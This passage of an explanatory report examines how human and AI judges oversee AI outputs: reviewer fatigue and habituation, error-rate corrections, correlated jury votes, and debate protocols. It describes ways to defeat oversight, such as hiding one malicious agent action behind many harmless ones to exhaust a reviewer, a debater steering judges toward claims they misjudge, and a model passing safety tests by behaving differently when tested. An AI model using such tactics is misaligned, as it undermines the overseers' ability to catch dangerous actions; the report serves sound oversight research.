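| Measure | Reviewers' first tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
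|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The submissions didn't get smaller over the period. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during 2025. This is a bigger problem than they suggest, because if the agents' code improved, reviewers would approve more of it and comment less, which is the pattern in the table. The comparison with human-written code doesn't rule this out, because human programmers weren't receiving the same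 updates.

The reviews therefore show that people changed how they treated AI-written code, but not that they missed more errors. Researchers could test whether they did by planting equally difficult defects in the first and last submissions each reviewer checks and comparing the catch rates.

### Evidence from professionals at work

Direct measurements of how catch rates change over a shift are hard to find for content moderators or annotators who rate chatbots' answers. Radiology has much better evidence, but it comes from radiologists reading images rather than checking an AI's work.

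Some evidence supports the common view that fatigue increases errors. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a comparison of preliminary and final readings of 8,062 images by ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies, which might have affected the patient, occurred in 2% of readings from the last two hours of a shift and 1% of earlier ones. Another analysis, of 2.9 million examinations, linked major discrepancies to longer shifts and heavier workloads. Busy shifts may also bring more difficult cases, so tiredness and overload may not be the only causes.

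The largest study of the vigilance decrement in practice found no clear sign of one. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, each read independently by two of 360 experts. Between the first and the 200th woman after a break of at least 20 minutes, the time an expert spent on each woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, with fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers found didn't change significantly.

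The order of the cases probably doesn't explain this. For about half of the women, the two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both experts became quicker and recalled fewer women as they went on. A small decline in detection is still possible, however. Within the uncertainty range, the odds of finding a cancer could fall by about a fifth over 200 women, which would lower a detection rate of 80% to about 76%. A Norwegian analysis that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss found a small decline of 5% over the first 100 cases, but it didn't establish whether fatigue was the cause.

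The English experts set their own pace and chose when to rest, while Mackworth's participants had to watch the clock continuously. This may be the most important difference for AI oversight, because a reviewer who can stop when tired is in a better position than one who must answer each prompt before the agent will continue.

### The parole judges

The best-known evidence that decision-makers tire comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) divided each day into three sessions separated by food breaks. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, then returned to about 65% after the break. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight experienced judges on 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking*.

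This pattern can show that the judges tired only if the cases at the end of a session were like those at the start. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in 2011 that they weren't, because prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

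Glöckner (2023) used a simulation to show that timing alone could produce much of the pattern. Suppose a hearing takes seven minutes when the judge grants parole and five when the judge refuses it. A judge who has six minutes left before lunch and can roughly guess the length of the next case will start it only if it looks like a refusal. The last ruling before lunch will then nearly always be a refusal, even if the judge isn't tired.

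Fatigue may still play some part, since later research in which cases were scheduled more arbitrarily found a similar but weaker pattern. But a drop from 65% to almost zero is far too large to attribute to hunger or tiredness when the order of cases could explain much of it.

The same artefact could easily appear in AI oversight. If a reviewer handles simple outputs in the morning and leaves the confusing ones for the afternoon, the catch rate will fall after lunch even if the reviewer is just as alert. Randomising the order of the outputs would separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of difficulty.

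### When asking more often makes oversight worse

If reviewers do tire, each unnecessary request makes them less likely to catch the next dangerous one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation, not an experiment on people. An automated guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring actions through and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

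$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

The capacity $C$ is the number of reviews a person can do before getting worse. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th review, 60% of them at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A guard that escalates 88% of harmless actions sends the reviewer 44 of them first, so the malicious action is the 45th one reviewed and has a 40% chance of getting through. A guard that escalates 26% sends 13 first, and the reviewer is still certain to catch the malicious action.

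Escalating too little is also dangerous, because the guard then approves harmful actions itself. The table shows Turan's results for 125 actions.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

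Turan stresses that this pattern follows from the assumed decline in reliability. The percentages are a poor guide to real oversight, because Turan considered about two-thirds of the 125 actions too risky to run without approval. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also very optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session, and if that is typical, adjusting the number of prompts can't help much on its own. The English mammography results suggest that the assumed decline is too steep for some experts, whose performance may hold up for 200 cases or more.

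A separate reason to escalate less is that reviewers miss a larger share of dangerous commands when those commands are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous and Wolfe's miss rates apply. A reviewer who sees all 1,000 will miss about three dangerous commands. If a filter first clears 900 harmless commands, 10% of the remainder are dangerous and the reviewer will miss about 1.6. If the filter wrongly clears one dangerous command, the total missed is about 2.4, which is still an improvement. If it wrongly clears two, the total is about 3.3, which is worse than having no filter. Whether fewer prompts make people safer therefore depends heavily on how good the filter is.

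### Warning signs

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations watch for signs that a reviewer's attention is fading. Review time might drop while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise when the agent's work gets more complicated. The reviewer might also disagree with the agent less often, stop asking for more evidence, or miss planted errors. The organisation could then give the reviewer a break or a different task, or add a second reviewer for long jobs.

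Falling review time is an ambiguous sign. The mammography experts spent a quarter less time on each case by the end of a long session, with no clear drop in the cancers they found. Recall rates rose again after each break, so forcing the experts to take a break would probably have caused more false alarms. Longer times can also mislead. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues analysed, the median delay between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably time spent in a queue.

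Fewer disagreements may likewise mean that the agent has improved. Missed planted errors are the most direct of these signs, and a sudden drop in review time could be a good reason to plant errors.

Monitoring can also change what reviewers do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their work to score well on whatever is measured. A reviewer whose manager penalises quick approvals can leave the window open for another minute before approving.

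## Correcting for judge error and pooling judges

Verdicts from tired, deferential or easily persuaded judges can still be useful if their employer knows how often the judges are wrong. The employer can use measured error rates to correct the results, or have several people judge each output and combine their verdicts. Both methods work well when the judges' mistakes are unrelated, but can fail badly when many judges make the same mistake.

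### Correcting an acceptance rate

Suppose judges accept 85% of a system's outputs, and tests with planted errors have shown that they accept 95% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. Let $\theta$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $s$ the share of correct outputs that judges accept, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $q$ the overall acceptance rate. Then

$$q = s\theta + a(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{q-a}{s-a}.$$

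Here $\theta$ is (0.85 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or about 82%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the same correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Even a three-point correction matters, because uncorrected acceptance rates also understate differences between systems. With these judges, each extra point of a system's accuracy raises its acceptance rate by only 0.55 points, so an improvement from 60% to 80% accuracy raises the acceptance rate only from 73% to 84%. About one in twelve of the outputs these judges accept is wrong, and the correction can't identify which ones.

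The formula divides by the gap between the two acceptance rates, so a small gap magnifies measurement errors. Throughout the table, judges accept 95% of correct outputs.

| False acceptance rate | Gap | Error in estimated accuracy if the measured acceptance rate is off by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55 points | 3.6 points |
| 70% | 25 points | 8 points |
| 90% | 5 points | 40 points |

If judges accept correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, the overall acceptance rate does not depend on the system's accuracy, and the correction formula divides by zero.

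The error rates are also estimates. If the employer measured them on 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs and then collected 10,000 verdicts, its estimate of 82% would still be uncertain by about seven points either way. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 test outputs, so collecting a million verdicts would hardly reduce it.

A bigger danger is that judges' error rates can change after they are measured. Suppose a developer trains the system further and its accuracy stays at 82%, but its wrong answers become more convincing, so judges accept 65% of them instead of 40%. Judges will now accept about 90% of all outputs. A developer who still corrects with the old 40% will calculate an accuracy of 90% and report an eight-point improvement that didn't happen.

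### When the labels used for the correction are wrong too

The same correction works for AI judges. People label a small sample of outputs to measure the AI judge's error rates, and the AI judge then labels the rest. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared this with the simpler method of having people check a random sample without an AI judge.

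Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairings on text questions and 56 on questions with images. An AI judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed for the same precision in only six text pairings and no image pairings. The largest reduction, about 31%, would have come from having GPT-5.5 judge a small Llama model. Having Claude Sonnet 5 judge GPT-5.5 would have quadrupled the number of labels needed, even though 84% of Sonnet's verdicts were right. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often as Sonnet.

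These comparisons favor the AI judges because they treat AI verdicts as free and assume that people can find enough correct and wrong outputs without extra searching. By the same formula, measuring the error rates of the human judges in the earlier example would take about 1.6 times as many trusted labels as checking the system directly. Correction therefore makes most sense when the verdicts already exist, or when one set of error rates applies to many systems.

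Human labels can also give a more accurate estimate if the people checking choose their sample carefully. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated checking 200 of them. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 points in the estimated accuracy, slightly better than the 2.8 expected from an ordinary random sample. Taking equal numbers from every group gave an error of 4.6 points, because many of the labels went to confidence levels that the model rarely used. Proportional sampling works even if the model's confidence isn't calibrated.

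All of this assumes that the human labels are right. If they aren't, the correction reproduces their errors. Suppose 80% of a system's outputs are correct, and the people labelling them accept 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They will mark 84% as correct. Now suppose an AI judge really accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Measured against the human labels, its false acceptance rate will appear to be 45%, because a quarter of the outputs that people rejected were correct. Putting the measured rates into the formula gives an accuracy of 84%, the same wrong figure that the human labels gave.

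In an appendix, Choi and colleagues derive a second correction that accounts for human labellers' mistakes, but they don't test it in an experiment. It requires the labellers' error rates, measured on outputs whose correct labels have been established more carefully. It also assumes that people and the AI judge make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if the same fluent argument can fool both. If the human error rates are unknown, one verdict per output isn't enough to work out the system's accuracy, though several may be.

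### Estimating error rates without a reference answer

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each judge's error rates from the verdicts alone. They applied it to doctors' assessments of whether patients were fit for an anaesthetic. For judges who accept or reject AI outputs, it works as follows:

1. Make a first guess at which outputs are wrong, usually by majority vote.
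2. Treat that guess as the truth, and calculate the base rate of error and each judge's catch rate and false rejection rate.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each output is wrong, so that reliable judges count for more.
4. Recalculate the rates in step 2 with these probabilities in place of the first guess, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

For the third step, suppose 20% of outputs are wrong and each of three judges has a 60% catch rate and a 10% false rejection rate. The odds that an output is wrong start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each rejection multiplies them by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each acceptance multiplies them by 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. If two judges reject an output and one accepts it, the odds are 0.25 × 6 × 6 × 0.44 ≈ 4, so the output is 80% likely to be wrong.

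It may seem impossible to learn how often people are wrong without knowing any right answers, but the pattern of agreement contains this information. In a simplified version, each judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, and their mistakes are independent. If two judges have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and agree on a share $g$ of outputs, then

$$2g - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1).$$

Suppose judges A and B agree on 74% of outputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives (0.48 × 0.32)/0.24 = 0.64, which is the square of $2p_A - 1$. So $2p_A - 1$ is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. The agreement rates would be identical if the three were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so we also have to assume that judges are generally better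 than chance.

The assumption of independent errors matters much more. Suppose judges A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, but B and C had the same training and are both wrong on 16% of outputs, instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. B and C then agree on 82% of outputs. This shared error inflates their estimated accuracy to 99% for B and 83% for C, while the estimate for A, the best judge, falls to 74%.

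If correct and wrong outputs are equally common and A disagrees with B and C, the method will assign a probability of about 99% to B and C being right, but they will be right only 31% of the time. An ordinary majority vote would choose the same answer without the false 99% probability.

Three judges who accept or reject don't provide enough information to detect the problem. The full model has seven unknowns (two error rates for each judge and the base rate), and the eight possible combinations of verdicts supply exactly seven independent frequencies. A fourth judge would provide extra information for checking the assumption. Planting a few known errors among the outputs would be a more direct check, because it would show that B and C missed the same ones.

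### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Many organisations pool judgments by majority vote. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, all three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of outputs and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This is an example of the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out, the original theorem assumes a choice between two options and equally competent voters who are independent and more likely to be right than wrong. Under those assumptions, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

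The table shows how the result changes when judges who are each right 70% of the time share mistakes.

| How their mistakes overlap | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| All wrong together on 20% of outputs, otherwise independent | 76.6% | 79.9% |
| Always wrong on the same outputs | 70% | 70% |
| Two of the three wrong together every time anyone is wrong | 55% | – |

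In the second row, adding judges cannot raise accuracy above 80%. The last row is contrived, but it shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than the individual judges.

Persuasion can lead judges to make the same mistake, and a majority vote can amplify it. With the shift that Liu and colleagues measured, a side using a manipulative style would win about 59% of single verdicts from judges who would otherwise split evenly. It would win 63% of majority votes among three such judges and 72% among eleven, assuming the judges otherwise decide independently. A larger jury cancels out more of the judges' individual quirks, so the shared bias decides more cases.

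Unanimity can also be misleading. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. When the hidden scores that determined who was right had a correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong on about 1.5% of questions.

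A rough way to measure the loss is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. When $K$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their verdicts reduces random error as much as averaging the verdicts of

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two. AI panels can be this redundant, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found. Its best single judge did better than the whole panel, because the vote diluted its verdicts with those of weaker models that made similar mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best model alone.

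Bowkis and colleagues think shared mistakes are especially dangerous when AI systems help decide whether a more capable successor is safe. Such a decision would combine many pieces of evidence, produced by AI agents with the same weights and training data and reviewed by people with the same biases. A company that treated the studies as independent could reach a disastrously overconfident conclusion, even if each study reported its uncertainty correctly.

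Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, such as that the model behaves the same way when it knows it's being tested. If the model passes every test whenever that assumption is false, its chance of passing all ten is at least one in twenty. In most sciences, experiments would eventually reveal the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't count on this, because they might release the unsafe model first.

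### Voting and discussion after a debate

In their experiment on little-known scientific and technological developments, Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge debates better than individuals. After reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and answering a second time, some of the 507 participants discussed the question for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. Others discussed it with two AI models that argued for opposite answers.

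The researchers formed groups afterwards by combining the verdicts of people who had read debates, rather than bringing people together to vote. Each group's verdict was either a simple majority or a vote that gave more confident judges more weight. The last column of the table gives the smallest sample size that fits the published percentages.

| Set-up | Before | After the arguments | After discussion | Approximate sample |
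|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – | 92 people |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – | 80 people |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | 127 people |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 105 people |
| Debate, simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% | – | 72 groups |
| Debate, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – | 72 groups |

Only the improvements for individual debate and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each, after adjusting for the number of tests).

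Most of the rise from 45.8% to 65.3% came from the debate rather than from voting. Individual group members' accuracy rose from about 47% to 61%. The simple majority was only one or two points more accurate than its members, and the weighted vote about four. Voting also lowered the starting figure, because when most people hold the wrong answer, a majority is wrong more often than its members are. A majority of three judges who are each right 61% of the time would be right about 67% of the time if their mistakes were independent, so the results are roughly what the jury theorem predicts.

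The samples are small, so the figures are imprecise. The true accuracy of the weighted vote could easily be anywhere from 54% to 75%, and it was right for only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority was. The individual judges of debates started unusually low, at 41.3%, and people who start that far below chance can gain nine points just by becoming unsure. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves from reliable sources, but no specialist checked them.

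After people had read the debate, discussing it with one another did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, a net change of one person. Talking to the two AI models raised accuracy by about three points, which could be due to chance. If discussion mostly leads people to adopt one another's views, it takes time and makes their verdicts less independent, so it's better to collect the votes before any discussion.

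The experiments with AI judges support this order. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and judges in the minority were about ten times as likely to change their answer as those in the majority. In panels of identical models, judges who held the right answer gave in more often than those who held the wrong one. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven varied models. Carro and colleagues varied the judges' personas as well as the models in those panels, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

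Confidence was more useful for deciding which human verdicts to keep. Among people who had read debates, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 and 75.0% of those with at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts (about 60) met the stricter threshold, and the rest were right about 56% of the time. An organisation that used the stricter threshold would need another way to judge almost three-quarters of its outputs, and a quarter of the verdicts it kept would still be wrong.

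### Juries against an adversary

Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a fixed statement to defend, whereas a debater trained to win could look for statements that judges tend to get wrong. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata study this risk theoretically in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue that systematic errors by judges could allow a dishonest debater to win, and that a diverse jury might prevent this because a flaw that fools one member may not fool the others. Adding more jurors doesn't help if they share the bias. Good average accuracy would be little reassurance, because a debater could steer the jury towards the claims it judges worst.

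Juries also multiply the amount of human work. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, identifies five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement and limited attention and throughput. Using three jurors per output would help with biased judgement but worsen the limits on attention and throughput.

Another approach is to change the rules of debate so that a few wrong verdicts can't decide the outcome. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one version for a judge who is wrong on a small share of questions that nobody can identify in advance. One debater, Alice, defends a claim by breaking it into smaller questions for the judge. Her opponent, Bob, tries to refute the claim and may overrule the judge's answers on, say, 1% of questions. If Alice's whole case depends on one answer, Bob will overrule it and win, so she needs an argument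 that holds up whichever 1% of answers are wrong.

This protection depends on which questions the 1% refers to. A judge who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions might be wrong on most of the strange ones that trained debaters raise. Developers can observe which questions come up in debates, but they still have to assume how often the judge is wrong about them. One reader of the proposal also pointed out that the questions relevant to a particular claim may make up far less than 1% of all questions. Bob could then overrule all of them, and Alice would lose even when she was right.

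### Paying and training judges

Employers can try to make judges less careless and less prone to exaggerate their confidence by paying for better verdicts. Liu and colleagues added $0.50 to a base payment of $4.50 when participants identified the real culprit. Every participant was eligible for the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. A bonus for correct verdicts also gives judges no reason to report their confidence honestly.

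Paying judges by a proper scoring rule rewards them for reporting their confidence honestly, but the incentive can be very weak. If a judge earns $1 minus the Brier penalty for each verdict, one who is 70% sure but claims to be 90% sure loses an average of 0.2² dollars, or four cents, compared with reporting 70%. Paying this way also doesn't help judges who are sincerely overconfident. The debate judges described earlier, for example, were still too confident near certainty despite a log score and a leaderboard.

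Training is better supported, although the evidence doesn't come from people judging AI outputs. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training, in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments. The forecasts were about world events that eventually had clear outcomes. Checklists are another option. Liu and colleagues mention research in which structured procedures made court judges' decisions more consistent. More consistent decisions might not be more accurate, because judges who follow the same checklist will all miss an error that it leaves out.

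Paying and training judges in these ways requires correct answers. When there are none, the simplest substitute is to pay judges for agreeing with one another. But a judge who finds a subtle flaw and expects 70% of colleagues to accept the output will earn more by accepting it too.

Peer prediction methods fix this by paying more for agreement on a rare verdict. Suppose judges normally reject 10% of outputs, and two judges each earn $10 if they both reject, $1.11 if they both accept, and nothing if they disagree. A judge who sees a flaw might think there is a 30% chance that a colleague will also reject. Rejecting then earns $3.00 on average and accepting earns $0.78. A judge who sees no flaw might put that chance at 8%. Rejecting then earns $0.80 on average and accepting earns $1.02. In both cases, the judge expects to earn more by reporting honestly, as long as the colleague is honest too.

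But if all the judges agreed to reject everything, each would earn $10 every time. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested a peer prediction method in a repeated online game and found that players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Most players were honest when their pay didn't depend on matching others, so the method made honest answers less common.

A related method is meant to identify questions that the majority gets wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that it isn't also expect most people to say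 yes, so "no" is more common than the group predicted. The method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. It works only if some judges know the right answer and realise that others don't, so it can't reveal an error that every judge makes.
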